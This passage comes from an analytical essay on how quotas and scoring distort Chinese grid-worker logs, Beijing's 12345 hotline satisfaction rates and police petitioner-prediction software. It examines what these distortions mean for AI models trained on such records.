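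Another worker in the same district explained why grid workers left serious problems out of the log. A government department has to fix a broken street lamp, for example, and departments that were slow or unable to solve a problem sometimes pushed it back onto the grid worker. It was easier to report 88 small matters a month. Workers who missed the target were summoned to the street office and told off.

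Grid workers in villages may also have little to report. In *激活社会*, 钱 (2025) studied a village in eastern China with five grids, where each grid worker had to file at least 25 work orders a month, or 125 for the village. One worker estimated that fewer than five matters a month needed reporting in their own grid, and perhaps a dozen in the whole village. If that is right, more than four-fifths of the required entries had to be filler. Workers met the quota by reporting roadside litter and clutter on people's doorsteps.

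Harder cases could disappear from the same kind of log for an innocent reason. A town official told 钱 that staff used to report damaged roads through the system. The transport department was willing to repair them but first had to get a budget approved, and the system counted an order as late after 30 working days. So staff stopped logging road damage and contacted the department directly. Residents may have been no worse off, but a model trained on the log would have no record of that damage.

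In a third village, in central China, 钱 found a grid without a high monthly quota. A young worker there used her rounds to help older residents pay bills, change light bulbs and get to the doctor. Others joined her, and the group grew to 103 volunteers. 钱 argues that lighter demands made this possible, but acknowledges that the worker was unusual. The case is good evidence that a grid can be useful without a quota, but one village can't show that dropping quotas elsewhere would have the same effect.

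Higher levels of government know about the padding. The district that 黄 and 丁 studied told its assessors to look for fake ledgers and deduct points for them. In the last months of 2017 the city also mobilised 194,300 people, about 40% of them police or auxiliaries, to check addresses, buildings, residents and organisations door to door. Teams went back two or three times when nobody was in. 黄 and 丁 conclude that a government can get accurate core data if it makes enough effort, and they object to dismissing all grid data as detached from reality.

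This is fair for addresses, which a team can check against an identity card or a lease. Grievances can't be checked that way, and a resident in dispute with the local government may not want to discuss it with a police officer at the door. In *Can Grid Governance Fix the Party-state's Broken Windows?*, Xu and He (2022) looked more directly at stability maintenance, observing grid work in a southern city for four months. They found that the grid gave the state real power to gather intelligence, but that conflicting priorities at different levels of government could hinder its use.

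### Targets that survive official cuts

Evidence from townships suggests that abolishing the quotas, an obvious remedy, may be difficult. Since 2019 the central government has campaigned to reduce paperwork and assessment for local officials. For *“隐性考核”*, 赵 (2026) interviewed more than 30 county and township officials in Hebei, Henan and Zhejiang. One county had cut its formal targets for townships from nearly 80 in 2021 to 19 in 2025, but much of the work continued as what 赵 calls "invisible evaluation".

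County departments now assigned work through WeChat groups that they later dissolved, by phone, in documents without an official number, or at online meetings in the evening. One propaganda department had dropped its annual quota of articles but kept phoning townships to ask for them, and hinted that the quota might return. Townships complied because the same departments hand out project money and score them on the remaining targets.

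赵 attributes this to the city's grading rather than to stubbornness. The city still graded the county departments on many of the old targets, which they couldn't meet without the townships. When one city bureau stopped grading its counties on transfers of collective land, a county dropped the target for its own bureau and for the townships, and let the townships handle the matter as they saw fit. 陈 (2025), a young official writing in *China Youth Daily*, also describes unnumbered papers replacing numbered ones in some places, but credits the campaign with considerable success overall.

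赵 studied townships, so it is uncertain whether grid quotas survive in the same way. If they do, the records will become harder to interpret. A developer can roughly adjust for a written quota like Daitou's because its size and starting date are known, but a quota set by telephone leaves no record of either, and entries made to satisfy it would look like voluntary reports.

### Proposals to feed grid reports into AI

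Some cities already gather grid data for automated systems. Shenzhen has recruited data workers since 2013 for a programme called Weaving the Net, which Zhao and Douglas-Jones (2023), in *Weaving the Net*, describe as designed to supply daily data to the city's "Smart Brain". Proposals to predict incidents from grid workers' reports are mostly at an earlier stage. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, has collected several:

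- Inspur Software Technology, a private company, has a 2024 patent for analysing the characteristics of events that grid workers report, in order to find patterns and speed up decisions.
- A research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government has published a plan for predicting incidents in cities from data that grid workers upload on portable terminals.
- Huawei has filed a patent for a neural network that works out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph, and can turn the scene into a 3D model.

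These are patents and a plan, and China Media Project calls it an open question whether all the systems it found, including others for predicting protests or flagging petitioners, will be fully deployed. Shanghai is buying an upgrade to its grid system, but for a different purpose. The tender, 上海市城乡建设和交通发展研究院's *上海市网格化管理信息系统暨住建领域“一网统管”项目(2026年升级改造)采购需求*, offers up to 1.65 million yuan for the upgrade by the end of 2026 and mentions AI and risk warnings in connection with housing and construction.

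Inspur's and Jiangxi's ideas would both depend on the event log, so padding and omissions in the log would affect both directly, however good the algorithm. Huawei's method might help if it worked and officials used it to check entries. It could expose workers who swap folders of photographs, since a colleague's photographs would come from the wrong grid, but it wouldn't catch a worker who photographed a heap of leaves in their own grid in May and uploaded the photograph in June.

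## Beijing's 12345 hotline and its scores

Beijing's 12345 hotline gives residents more control over how their complaints are recorded than they have over what a petition office registers or a grid worker uploads. Anyone can call about a problem such as a blocked drain or unpaid wages, and after officials have dealt with it, the hotline centre asks the caller whether the problem was fixed. Since 2019 the city has ranked its subdistricts and townships on these answers, under a reform known as *jiesu jiban*, or "swift response to public complaints". Other Chinese cities run hotlines on the same number, and some score officials similarly.

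### From a call to a ranking

*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes a case from spring 2020, when a Beijing resident reported leaking sewage to 12345. Software identified the responsible bodies and sent the case to the street office (the government of a subdistrict) and the local water authority. A team assembled within an hour, sealed off the leak and had the pipe replaced within half a day.

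Operators answer simple questions on the spot and turn the rest into work orders. According to the city's own report on the reform, *北京党建引领接诉即办改革报告* (2021), an order goes directly to one of 343 subdistricts and townships, or to the department or public company responsible, without waiting for the district government. The deadline is two hours, 24 hours, seven days or 15 days, depending on the kind of request. A street office that can't solve the problem alone can "blow the whistle" to summon other departments to the site. If several bodies share the responsibility, the first to receive the order must see it through.

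After the deadline the hotline centre contacts the caller. Zhang, Zhai and Li (2023), in *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness*, give the three yes-or-no questions behind the scores:

- The **response rate** is the share of callers who say that the government responded.
- The **resolution rate** is the share who say that it resolved the issue.
- The **satisfaction rate** is the share who say that they are satisfied with its response.

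The city says it contacts every caller, while Zhang and colleagues describe a random sample. In both accounts, "resolved" means that the caller said the problem was resolved. This is better than relying on the street office's own report, although a caller may not know whether a repair will last.

In the first years, the score was the plain average of the three rates. *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a township with rates of 100%, 83.2% and 80.5%, which scored 87.9. A street office that phoned everyone back but fixed nothing would still have scored 33. By late 2021, the city was giving more weight to resolution and satisfaction.

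Every month the city publishes lists of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring subdistricts and townships. The city's party secretary announces them at a meeting that local leaders have to attend, and the leaders of the lowest-scoring places must explain themselves. The results also count in officials' regular assessments. In Huairou district, the party secretary moved the monthly review meeting to whichever subdistrict or township had come last.

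### Rates close to 100%

The official rates have risen almost continuously. The first two rows below come from the city's 2021 report, and the third comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Putting People First for a Better Life Together* (2022). The last two come from annual reports by the city's data bureau (北京市政务服务和数据管理局), *2024年北京12345市民服务热线年度数据分析报告* (2025) and *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (2026).

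| Date | Resolved | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | 53% | 65% |
| November 2021 | 89% | 92% |
| December 2022 | 94% | 95% |
| 2024 | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| 2025 | 97.3% | 97.7% |

Satisfaction is higher than resolution in every row, so some callers were evidently content with an answer that didn't solve their problem. In 2025 the hotline received 25.8 million requests, answered 16.4 million directly and sent 9.4 million to other bodies. If the resolution rate applied to all the requests it sent on, about 250,000 would have remained unresolved.

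The total number of requests is a poor measure of the mood of Beijing's residents, because many online platforms are registered in the city and customers all over China call its hotline about refunds and concert tickets. Requests about platforms rose by 1.609 million in 2025 and the total rose by 1.607 million, so requests about everything else hardly changed. The subdistricts and townships received only about 1.08 million cases, or roughly 260 a month each.

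### Evidence that officials respond

The reform probably improved services. Li, Zeng and Liu compared complaint handling in 2017 and 2018 with the four years after the reform, using 42 interviews and more than 60 hours of observation. A street-level official told them that before 2019 people were most afraid of taking on a job that wasn't theirs, so the best course was to prove it was someone else's. In 2018 a sinkhole in a busy road stayed open for nearly two months while the complaint went from the urban management bureau to the street office and then to the traffic police.

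The new system made this harder. When a resident reported an illegal building in an alley in June 2019, the software sent the case to the street office and two district bureaus at once, and a delay by any of them would lower the scores of all three. At a district meeting, one street office director put the live scores on the screen and told a bureau chief that his missing inspection report was lowering them. Average handling time fell from more than 20 days to fewer than five. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share they resolved together rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022.

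These last two figures are stronger evidence than the satisfaction rate, because a polite phone call might raise satisfaction but wouldn't get three departments to tear down a wall. But the study has no comparison city, and the interviewees it lists are all officials, community workers or hotline staff. Its 97% resolution rate for the end of 2022 is also probably a mistake or a different measure, since the Academy's report from that December gives 94% and the city described its 96.7% in 2024 as a further rise.

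Two statistical studies examined the ranking itself. Wei and colleagues compared governments just inside the monthly "shame roll" of the ten lowest scorers with those just outside it. This comparison (a regression discontinuity design) comes close to an experiment, since the governments have almost the same scores and little except the public shaming separates them. The study covers 333 subdistricts and townships over ten months between March 2019 and April 2020. Going on the shame roll raised the next month's score by an extra 4.4 points and the rank by about 27 places. Governments that just made the "honor list" of the top ten improved by 36 places less than those that just missed it.

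Zhang and colleagues studied the whole ranking from February 2019 to December 2020 and estimated that the lowest-ranked governments improved by as much as 10 points the next month, while the highest-ranked slipped by about 5. Some of this would happen anyway, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by an ordinary one. When the researchers allowed for that, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Officials said that they moved staff onto complaints after a bad month, and that career advancement depended more on other goals, such as attracting investment.

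The rankings clearly change what officials do. How this affects residents is less clear, because both studies measure improvement by the same score that officials are trying to raise. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that astute officials may find ways to lift their scores and that they did not examine residents' real views. Wenzhao Li of Renmin University is an author of all three studies, so results from an independent team would be useful.

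Two other Renmin researchers defend the scores in a 2026 commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, arguing that the rates force departments to deliver results rather than get by with documents and meetings. Their argument is most convincing for problems like potholes and drains. In autumn 2022, complaints about Covid lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline, and Li, Zeng and Liu say that street-level staff couldn't resolve them. The Academy's figures of 94% and 95% appeared that December. They may describe an earlier period, but anyone who relied on them would not have known that the hotline was failing on one of the year's most serious grievances.

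### How officials get a "satisfied"

When average scores are high, one dissatisfied caller can also sharply lower a township's rank. 柳 (2024), in *莫让"满意率"成基层考核紧箍咒*, describes 12345 scoring in an unnamed part of western China, where nearly 80% of townships and subdistricts received full marks each month. If a township there handled 20 complaints and one caller was dissatisfied, its satisfaction rate would be 95%, but it would rank in roughly the bottom fifth. Each month, the three lowest-ranked are named in a circular and have to explain themselves.

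A dissatisfied caller may well have a valid complaint about old sewers, broken roads or pollution, but the hotline passes it to a township that has neither the money nor the legal power to fix the problem. Other demands have no chance of being met, such as holding the university entrance exam again because a child did badly. Staff still need each caller to say they are satisfied, so they spend their time placating people. 柳 warns that this could lead to falsified data, but gives no proven case.

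Beijing's case numbers are larger, so one caller matters less. Each dissatisfied caller would lower the satisfaction rate of a subdistrict with 260 cases a month by about 0.4 percentage points, if the centre reached everyone. That is still sizeable when the city's average is only 2.3 points below 100%.

The documented cheating comes from other satisfaction surveys, not from 12345. *防止满意度调查"讨满意"* (姜 and 周, 2023) describes a sheet found in a village home in the Dabie Mountains that listed 11 survey questions with the right answers, such as "satisfied". Elsewhere, a local political-legal system, the branch of government that includes the police and courts, told residents not to use lukewarm words like "okay" or "not bad". Anyone who produced a recording of themselves answering "satisfied" or "safe" would earn 100 to 300 yuan. The authorities held six officials accountable for falsifying that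 survey.

Another case in the same article seems more relevant to the hotline. Someone in eastern China whose work involved dealing with the local government received a satisfaction call, asked whether it was anonymous, and learned that the survey recorded names. The person then felt able to say only "satisfied", though nobody had offered money or supplied an answer. A 12345 call-back can't be anonymous either, since the centre has to ring the person who complained, and the street office that handled the complaint may well know who that was. This hardly matters for a complaint about a noisy air conditioner, but someone in a dispute with the street office itself has more reason to be careful.

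### The State Council steps in

In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion on 12345 hotlines nationwide (国务院办公厅 2025). It told local governments not to set unrealistic targets or focus too narrowly on rankings, and not to give townships work that belongs to specialist departments. These instructions directly address the complaints that 柳 had reported, but they don't ban rankings or say how high a target may be. Beijing had already announced that it would improve how it evaluates complaint handling and follow unresolved cases more closely (Beijing Municipal Government, *Upgraded 12345*, 2025).

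The opinion also says local governments should use the data to deal with common problems before people complain, prepare for seasonal ones, and give early warning of complaints that carry risk so that they don't spread or escalate. It does not define a risky complaint or say who should respond to one. The term could cover a smell of gas in a stairwell or thirty unpaid workers who say they will block a road.

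Other parts of the opinion could lower the number of complaints without settling any. Hotlines should generally merge repeated complaints, and direct people to the proper legal route if their case needs a court or arbitration or is already in the petition system. They should also report to the police callers who maliciously disrupt the hotline. Two offices working on one case waste time and may contradict each other, so there are sensible reasons for these rules. But merging forty neighbours' calls about a factory also hides how many people share the grievance. Under Henan province's slightly stricter draft rules, in 河南省人民政府's *关于进一步规范和提升12345政务服务便民热线服务的通知* (2025), hotlines should not accept court and petition matters at all.

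### Fewer complaints of the same kind

Some experts now want to score officials on whether complaints of the same kind become rarer. *完善政务热线考评体系助力"未诉先办"提质增效* (顾 and 章, 2026), an article by two researchers at the Central Party School, says that current scoring gives this too little weight. Current scoring mostly measures how well officials handled each work order, so a street office can earn ten good marks for patching the same pothole ten times but only one for resurfacing the road.

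They are also wary of scoring by the decline alone, because preventive work takes a long time to show results. They would give points for the preventive steps themselves, as recorded on a digital platform. That could recreate the problem with grid quotas, since staff can log any number of inspections that prevent nothing.

Anyang, a city in Henan, is held up as a model. Each month its hotline staff pick two or three kinds of complaint that are common and rising, and the city's leaders choose one. The party secretary then holds a meeting, phones residents from randomly chosen work orders and decides on a remedy, and the party's discipline inspectors follow up. After 12 such meetings, Anyang reported solving more than 50,000 problems and a drop of over 30% in daily complaints of the same kinds.

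Phoning residents from the meeting is a good check on officials' claims. The 30% is harder to interpret, because the article doesn't give the periods compared or a figure for other complaints. Anyang also chose its topics partly because complaints about them were rising. Complaints about cold radiators might rise sharply in December and be gone by April whatever the party secretary did. The city probably has the data for a fairer test, since each month's shortlist contained one or two topics that the leaders didn't choose. If complaints about those topics kept rising over the same months, the meetings probably made a difference, at least to the number of calls, but if they fell by 25%, the meetings achieved little.

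Whether they made a difference to the problems is a separate question. If the complaints were about leaking pipes, for example, a 30% fall could mean fewer leaks or a lower recording rate, with as many leaks but fewer households ringing. Other measurements could tell these apart:

| Measurement | If there are fewer leaks | If people only ring less |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of randomly chosen buildings | Inspectors find fewer leaks | Inspectors find as many as before |
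| Household survey asking who had a leak and who reported it | Fewer households had one | As many had one, but fewer reported it |
| Complaints through other channels | Steady or falling | Steady or rising |

People also call less for harmless reasons. Zhang Xiaojin of Tsinghua University, interviewed by 郑 (2026), attributes slowing or falling call volumes in many cities to people using online services instead. Changes in counting can also lower the figures. The number of cases Beijing's hotline sent to other bodies fell by 15.3% in 2025, but according to a footnote in the annual report, the city had stopped including cases handled by companies with a direct "green channel" to the hotline.

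The same caution applies to the complaints that matter most for unrest. Complaints about pay fell from 743,000 in 2024 to 707,000 in 2025, and those about demolition and relocation fell from 310,000 to 276,000. These disputes often end up in arbitration, the courts or the petition system, so knowing whether cases there also fell would help show whether the disputes themselves became less common.

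Rewarding places for having no complaints makes the complaint count less trustworthy. Tongzhou district gives money to communities and villages with perfect scores or no complaints, although they have to spend it on residents' urgent problems. The city's 2021 report also praises a village in Fangshan district for having no hotline complaints. The village may settle its problems early, as the report says, but a village committee could earn the same praise by discouraging people from calling.

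Beijing's Dongcheng district received 2,305 complaints from delivery riders in the first half of 2025, many of them about parking, finding restaurants and changing batteries. Officials marked out parking and added battery cabinets on Guijie, a street full of restaurants. A rider told People's Daily (2025) that he used to queue for 20 minutes to change a battery, and that he could now change it and collect his order in under five. This is only one rider's account, but it is a better kind of evidence because anyone could check it by timing the process, and it would remain true if riders stopped calling the hotline.

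### What AI does in the hotline

Most of the AI in use sorts and answers requests. Beijing's software recognises speech, answers routine questions online and helps route complaints. According to the CGTN commentary, a work order goes out an average of 3.7 minutes after a call is received. Luoyang, another city in Henan, trained large language models on several million past work orders. An official there told 中国城市报 (2026) that the system's routing and its suggested wording for operators had a combined accuracy of more than 80% when people checked them.

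Past orders are a reasonable source of labels for this job, but they also reflect operators' old habits. If operators used to send every sewer complaint to a township that couldn't pay for repairs, a model trained on their choices will do the same and score well in testing. Following the State Council's instruction to stop overloading townships would then require new labels, or at least a rule that overrides the old ones.

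The State Council also encourages cities to try using AI to analyse complaints and call people back. Automated calls would ask everyone the question in the same words, giving staff one less opportunity to coax a better answer, but they would not help people who are afraid of the street office.

Forecasting is less developed. By 2021 Beijing's hotline centre was working with Tsinghua University and a data company to project trends in complaints by combining calls with population, weather and housing records. According to CGTN, the city also plans an AI agent for the hotline and an "urban sentiment index". If the index relies on calls, it will include a lot about online shopping but little about disputes that the hotline has sent to the courts or the petition office. 顾 and 章 say that in many other places analysis still consists of monthly or quarterly summaries, and that the software can't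 detect a slow rise in one kind of complaint until the calls arrive in bulk.

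## Police software that flags petitioners and possible protests

Chinese police have bought software meant to warn them before a petitioner reaches Beijing or a crowd forms. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from tender documents, patents and sales talks, which show what police wanted or what a company promised. There is much less evidence of how well the software works.

Officials present the aim as preventing crime and disorder. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reports that Meng Jianzhu, then China's security chief, briefed the party's top leaders in 2017 on using AI to predict threats to social order. *AI-empowered safety* (蔺, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. But a national count of recorded cases can't show how much AI contributed,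 and the article's examples are mostly patrol robots, fraud warnings and earthquake alerts.

AI platforms are also a workaround for China's fragmented internal security bureaucracy, according to Mei (2026) in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study from the research institute RAND. Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security but left the bureaucracy fragmented, and the platforms are meant to give the central leadership a better view of it. That view will still depend partly on the data local police enter.

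| System | Status | What it flags or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Police Cloud, Shandong | Reported in use by 2015 | A person on a watch list arrives in the area |
| Nanning police software | Bought in 2020 | More than three listed people check into the same or nearby hotels |
| Hikvision software, Tianjin | Bought in 2022 | A petitioner is likely to travel to Beijing |
| SDIC Intelligence, Dongguan and a south-western county | Contracts won in 2024 | No single event; it profiles people's movements |
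| Geedge Networks | Research | What a "harmful" person may do next |
| Chongqing system | Patent | Strong emotion, or signs of a troubled life |
| Fujian system | Patent | An abnormal build-up of people |
| Guizhou system | Patent | A "social governance incident" |

In some of these systems, an officer writes a rule, and the software flags anyone who meets it. These systems don't learn from past outcomes, so they have no label in the strict sense.

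### Alerts about people already on a list

In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security ordered police to build provincial Police Clouds, which combine records on each person from many offices and companies. Human Rights Watch's 2017 analysis, *China*, drew on tender documents from Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin. In the Shandong city of Weihai, police planned to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries. These included patients' illnesses, and petitioners' names and reasons for petitioning.

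The ministry has seven categories of "focus personnel", the people it most wants police to watch. The categories include petitioners, people who "undermine stability", wanted persons and major criminals. Police don't have to tell people when they are listed, and there is no legal way to challenge a listing.

A Shandong system called "Morning at 8" sends officers a daily phone message about such people entering their area. *Shandong Legal Daily* described a September 2015 alert that a drug user had checked into a hotel. Officers went to check on him, found that the authorities had once punished his sister for "endangering state security", and put him under key-person monitoring. The alert was accurate, but it led to closer monitoring of a man who had apparently done nothing that day except check in.

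The New York Times found the same reliance on lists when it reviewed hundreds of procurement documents for a 2022 investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *An Invisible Cage*. In more than 100 of them, police wanted to track key persons. One product let officers create their own alarms by filling in blanks, for example to send a warning when four people with a history of protest entered the same park. That alarm would go off whether the four were planning a demonstration or meeting to play cards, and it would miss anyone protesting for the first time. Experts told the Times that police rarely remove anyone from these databases.

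The records also had gaps. Academics cited by Human Rights Watch said that other agencies resisted sharing data and that frontline officers often collected incomplete information. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), from a blog by journalists who worked in China, describes a 2018 police-data handbook with screenshots from Hunan, where software warned of "high risk" people arriving. The bloggers say poor data entry used to be a major weakness, but they think automatic collection has since made the system much more effective. They recall how quickly police found them on reporting trips to Xinjiang.

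### A score for travelling to Beijing

The Tianjin software is closer to a true forecast, because it scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. It bases the scores on their family and social ties, past trips and personal circumstances. Officers can also describe a petitioner's temperament as "paranoid", "meticulous" or "short tempered". The procurement document specifies a higher risk level for people who have low social status or have been through a major tragedy. Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance cameras, supplies the software, and Tianjin police run it in cooperation with police in Beijing and Hebei.

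A tragedy may well be the reason someone petitions. Police use information about it to help decide whom to stop, though an official could use it to help decide whose case to settle first.

The document says the data will later train machine-learning models. If the label is a recorded trip, the models will learn most about the petitioners whom police find easiest to track. Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old from Shandong, has petitioned for most of his adult life over the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. To reach Beijing, he turns off his phone, pays in cash, buys train tickets to false destinations and hires private drivers. The Tianjin system has a feature for people who change vehicles to avoid detection. Zhang says officers now come to his house whenever he turns off his phone, so police apparently treat that precaution as a warning sign.

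Some tender documents also ask for a "red list" of people the software must ignore. One from Guangdong specified that government officials be on the list. Where police use such a list, the software can track a petitioner to Beijing while ignoring the official the petition accuses.

The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu, have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in a few years. Men usually seize them, often before they leave. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the family's tickets, hotel bookings, calls and messages go to the government, and that more than a dozen cameras surround their house. The dispute began in 2009, when local authorities ordered them off their land. A judge ruled in 2015 that the land seizure was illegal, but officials soon told them the judgment was being overturned.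 Police have spent about $37,000 to stop the family's "abnormal petitioning".

By the family's own account, warnings that they were about to travel would usually have been right. But it is easy to predict that people who have tried to reach Beijing 19 times will try again. The land dispute remains unresolved. Police and the provincial authorities didn't respond to the Associated Press. IBM, which helped design earlier Chinese police systems, said any current misuse of them was outside its control.

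### What companies sell and what police have signed for

Wang's New York Times report *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (2025) describes a police-technology conference in Beijing. A researcher for the Ministry of Public Security suggested training patrol robots to look for protest banners. The head of one company said its software could help police understand a person's state of mind from their medical history, online shopping and smart appliances. Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked.

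Procurement records are better evidence than a speech because they show that a government agreed to pay. SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company at the conference, won a contract of about $2 million in 2024 to help Dongguan profile phone users by their movements, deliveries and contact lists. It also won a contract to supply a county in south-western China with software that analyses where people go. One copy of the article puts the price of the county's contract at $2 million, while Wang's syndicated text puts it at $200,000. Neither copy mentions protests in describing the contracts, and neither contract shows that the profiles predict anything.

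Hikvision's technical documents mention protests. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2022) includes a report that police could set alarms for "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration" and for threats to petition, on the same list as gambling and fire hazards. The list does not show how often the alarms are accurate.

Firms at a Beijing police exhibition in June 2026 offered cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and core motivation, according to *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026). A buyer could check the pulse reading against a medical monitor, but no instrument measures motivation, so a developer would have to use somebody's opinion as the label.

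### The Chongqing petitioner patent

The Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing designed a system for rooms where citizens meet officials. Noise sensors and facial recognition would detect strong emotion and alert police. The designers also included "life observations". As China Media Project describes them, a person is high-risk after any of the following:

- posting inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month
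- going more than a year without steady work, or having no social security
- being homeless
- staying indoors for seven days or more

A hypothetical builder hurt his back at work and has been petitioning for compensation for 14 months. He can't work. He spends a bad week in bed, posts four angry comments about his employer, and shouts when a clerk tells him to come back next month. He now meets three of the life observations and has set off the noise sensor, all because of the injury and the delay in dealing with it. He appears more dangerous the longer the office takes. Paying him might remove most of the signs, but the alert goes to the police.

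Officials can cause one of the signs, seven days spent indoors, by having guards keep a petitioner at home at a sensitive time. But a retired teacher with a good pension who calmly organises forty neighbours to petition the provincial government would show none of the signs.

The emotion alarm has a more defensible use. Years of failed petitioning drive some people to desperate acts, and a quick warning might help staff prevent an assault or a suicide attempt. A person's employment record adds little to such a warning, since staff need to know what is happening in the room.

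### Crowds and personalities

The Fujian Police Academy's AI system would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn police when a gathering starts to develop into a "potential mass incident". If it missed an incident, it would review the recordings to improve detection. China Media Project describes no similar step for false alarms. A system that learns only from the incidents it misses will probably become more sensitive and flag more harmless gatherings, such as queues and groups of football fans.

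Crowd warnings can also protect the people in the crowd. Zhejiang Dahua's *Abnormal person gathering early warning method and system and related device* (2020), a patent application that is now inactive, mentions traffic jams and stampedes, but its example is victims of illegal fundraising who gather near a major event. A camera could warn of a crush by counting people, without knowing whether they were fraud victims.

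In an August 2025 patent, Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from a person's personality, long-term emotional state and "exposure to negative cultural influences". The patent doesn't specify how anyone would collect data on those influences. Its risk signs include a criminal record, drug use, serious mental illness and tense family relationships. These signs could describe both a violent man and a woman with an old shoplifting conviction who has left an abusive husband.

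"Social governance incident" is also a broad label. If it covered both riots and quarrels over parking, the model could score well on average by predicting the quarrels, which are far more common. A general language model can produce a plausible judgement without having seen any local outcomes, so someone would need to check its forecasts against what people later did.

### Geedge's unfinished research

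Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In 2025 somebody leaked its internal documents. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) studied minutes and progress reports from its research teams. Geedge's researchers were exploring whether large language models could combine intercepted data, such as location histories, browsing and social ties, into profiles of people deemed "harmful". They hoped to predict what those people would do next and with whom.

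Whether a person is labeled harmful depends on who does the labeling. If the training examples come from police lists, a model will learn to find people who resemble those the police already suspect.

The 2024 documents mention "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that large models need. The company's researchers then moved towards knowledge graphs, which store people, places and the connections between them. A knowledge graph can show that two people visited the same address, but it doesn't by itself predict that they will protest. Benson and Goldstein attribute the change largely to American export controls and argue for stricter ones. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but the documents come from one company, and its researchers may also have found knowledge graphs, the older method, easier to use.

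The leaked papers are in one way better evidence than a sales brochure, because the researchers wrote them for colleagues. The papers show a serious attempt to build predictive surveillance, but Benson and Goldstein say its current capabilities remain unclear.

### Forecasts that police prevent from coming true

Suppose software predicts that a petitioner will go to Beijing tomorrow, and police keep her at home. The fact that she didn't go doesn't show that the prediction was right, because she may have been planning to go to Beijing or she may have been planning to visit her sister.

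| | Police stop the person | Police don't stop the person |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | No trip, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right | A trip means the forecast was right; no trip means a false alarm |
| Not flagged | No trip, and nobody learns whether the person would have gone | A trip means the software missed it; no trip means it was right |

If police stop all 100 people whom the software flags, they can report 100 prevented trips to Beijing, whether 80 of those people had planned to go or only five. Police see an error only when someone the software didn't flag turns up in Beijing, and the obvious way to make that happen less often is to flag more people.

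Retraining can make this worse. If officers record each stop as a prevented trip and the developer labels it as a 1, the software's warnings will be counted as correct whether or not the person was going to travel. If the developer labels it as a 0, the warnings will be counted as wrong even when the stop did prevent a trip, as happens with disputes that a mediator heads off.

The later police act on a warning, the easier it is to tell whether it was correct. If they stop a woman outside the petition office with a letter in her hand, she was clearly going to petition. If they stop her at a railway station, a ticket to Beijing is weaker evidence, and at home there may be no evidence at all.

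Police could test the software's predictions by leaving a random sample of flagged people alone and counting how many travelled. But according to experts and public police reports cited by the New York Times, officers are judged on how they respond to automated alarms and how well they prevent protests. An officer who let someone travel as part of a test would take a considerable personal risk.

The rarity of real threats also makes warnings unreliable. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand warnings would be right.

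This objection applies much more to scanning the public than to tracking known petitioners. If 300 of 1,000 repeat petitioners planned to travel, a system with the same accuracy would correctly flag 297 of them and wrongly flag seven of the other 700. Anastasopoulos and Lian also say AI is far more reliable when the state already has a suspect.

Potential attackers are harder to identify. In November 2024 a man drove a car into people at a sports centre in Zhuhai and killed 35. Xi told officials to control such risks at their source and resolve disputes early, and some local governments began looking for people with failed investments, broken relationships or mental illness. Many people fit that description, and almost none of them will attack anyone. Offering them mediation or medical care may still be worthwhile, because it can help people who were never dangerous, but putting them on a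 watch list harms those who are wrongly flagged, which will be nearly all of them.

### Does accuracy matter if people are afraid?

Some researchers think such software can serve the authorities well without being accurate. Noam Yuchtman, an economist then at the London School of Economics, told the New York Times that where there is little political accountability, a system that frequently sends police to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao of the University of California San Diego similarly told Wang that people who believe they are being watched will think twice about doing anything the government might dislike.

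On this view, the system's purpose is signal suppression, meaning that fewer people try to petition or protest, whatever their grievances. It should therefore be judged by whether attempts become rarer. The difficulty of testing individual predictions matters less, because police no longer need to know whether a particular person would have travelled.

Accuracy must still matter somewhat, though, because fear of a police visit gives people a reason to stay quiet only if staying quiet makes a visit less likely. If the software flags people because they are poor or lost a child, they can't avoid being flagged, and may conclude that they have little to lose by petitioning.

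Deterrence can also lead rulers to mistake silence for support, as other forms of signal suppression do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the exaggerated reputation of these systems a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In November 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns broke out across China despite the cameras. Lockdowns were the main cause, so the protests are weak evidence that surveillance provoked the anger, but surveillance evidently hadn't deterred people from expressing it. The authorities later detained some of the protesters.

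The most persistent petitioners may be the hardest to deter. In July 2024, Yang's wife took a letter for Xi to the leadership compound in Beijing. In it, she complained that officials were using violence and kidnapping to stop her from petitioning. Men in black tackled her to the ground, and she spent more than a month in jail. Zhang Yuqiao, who was already petitioning about his parents, now also petitions over what he says is police targeting of his family.

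## The police platform that flagged people for detention in Xinjiang

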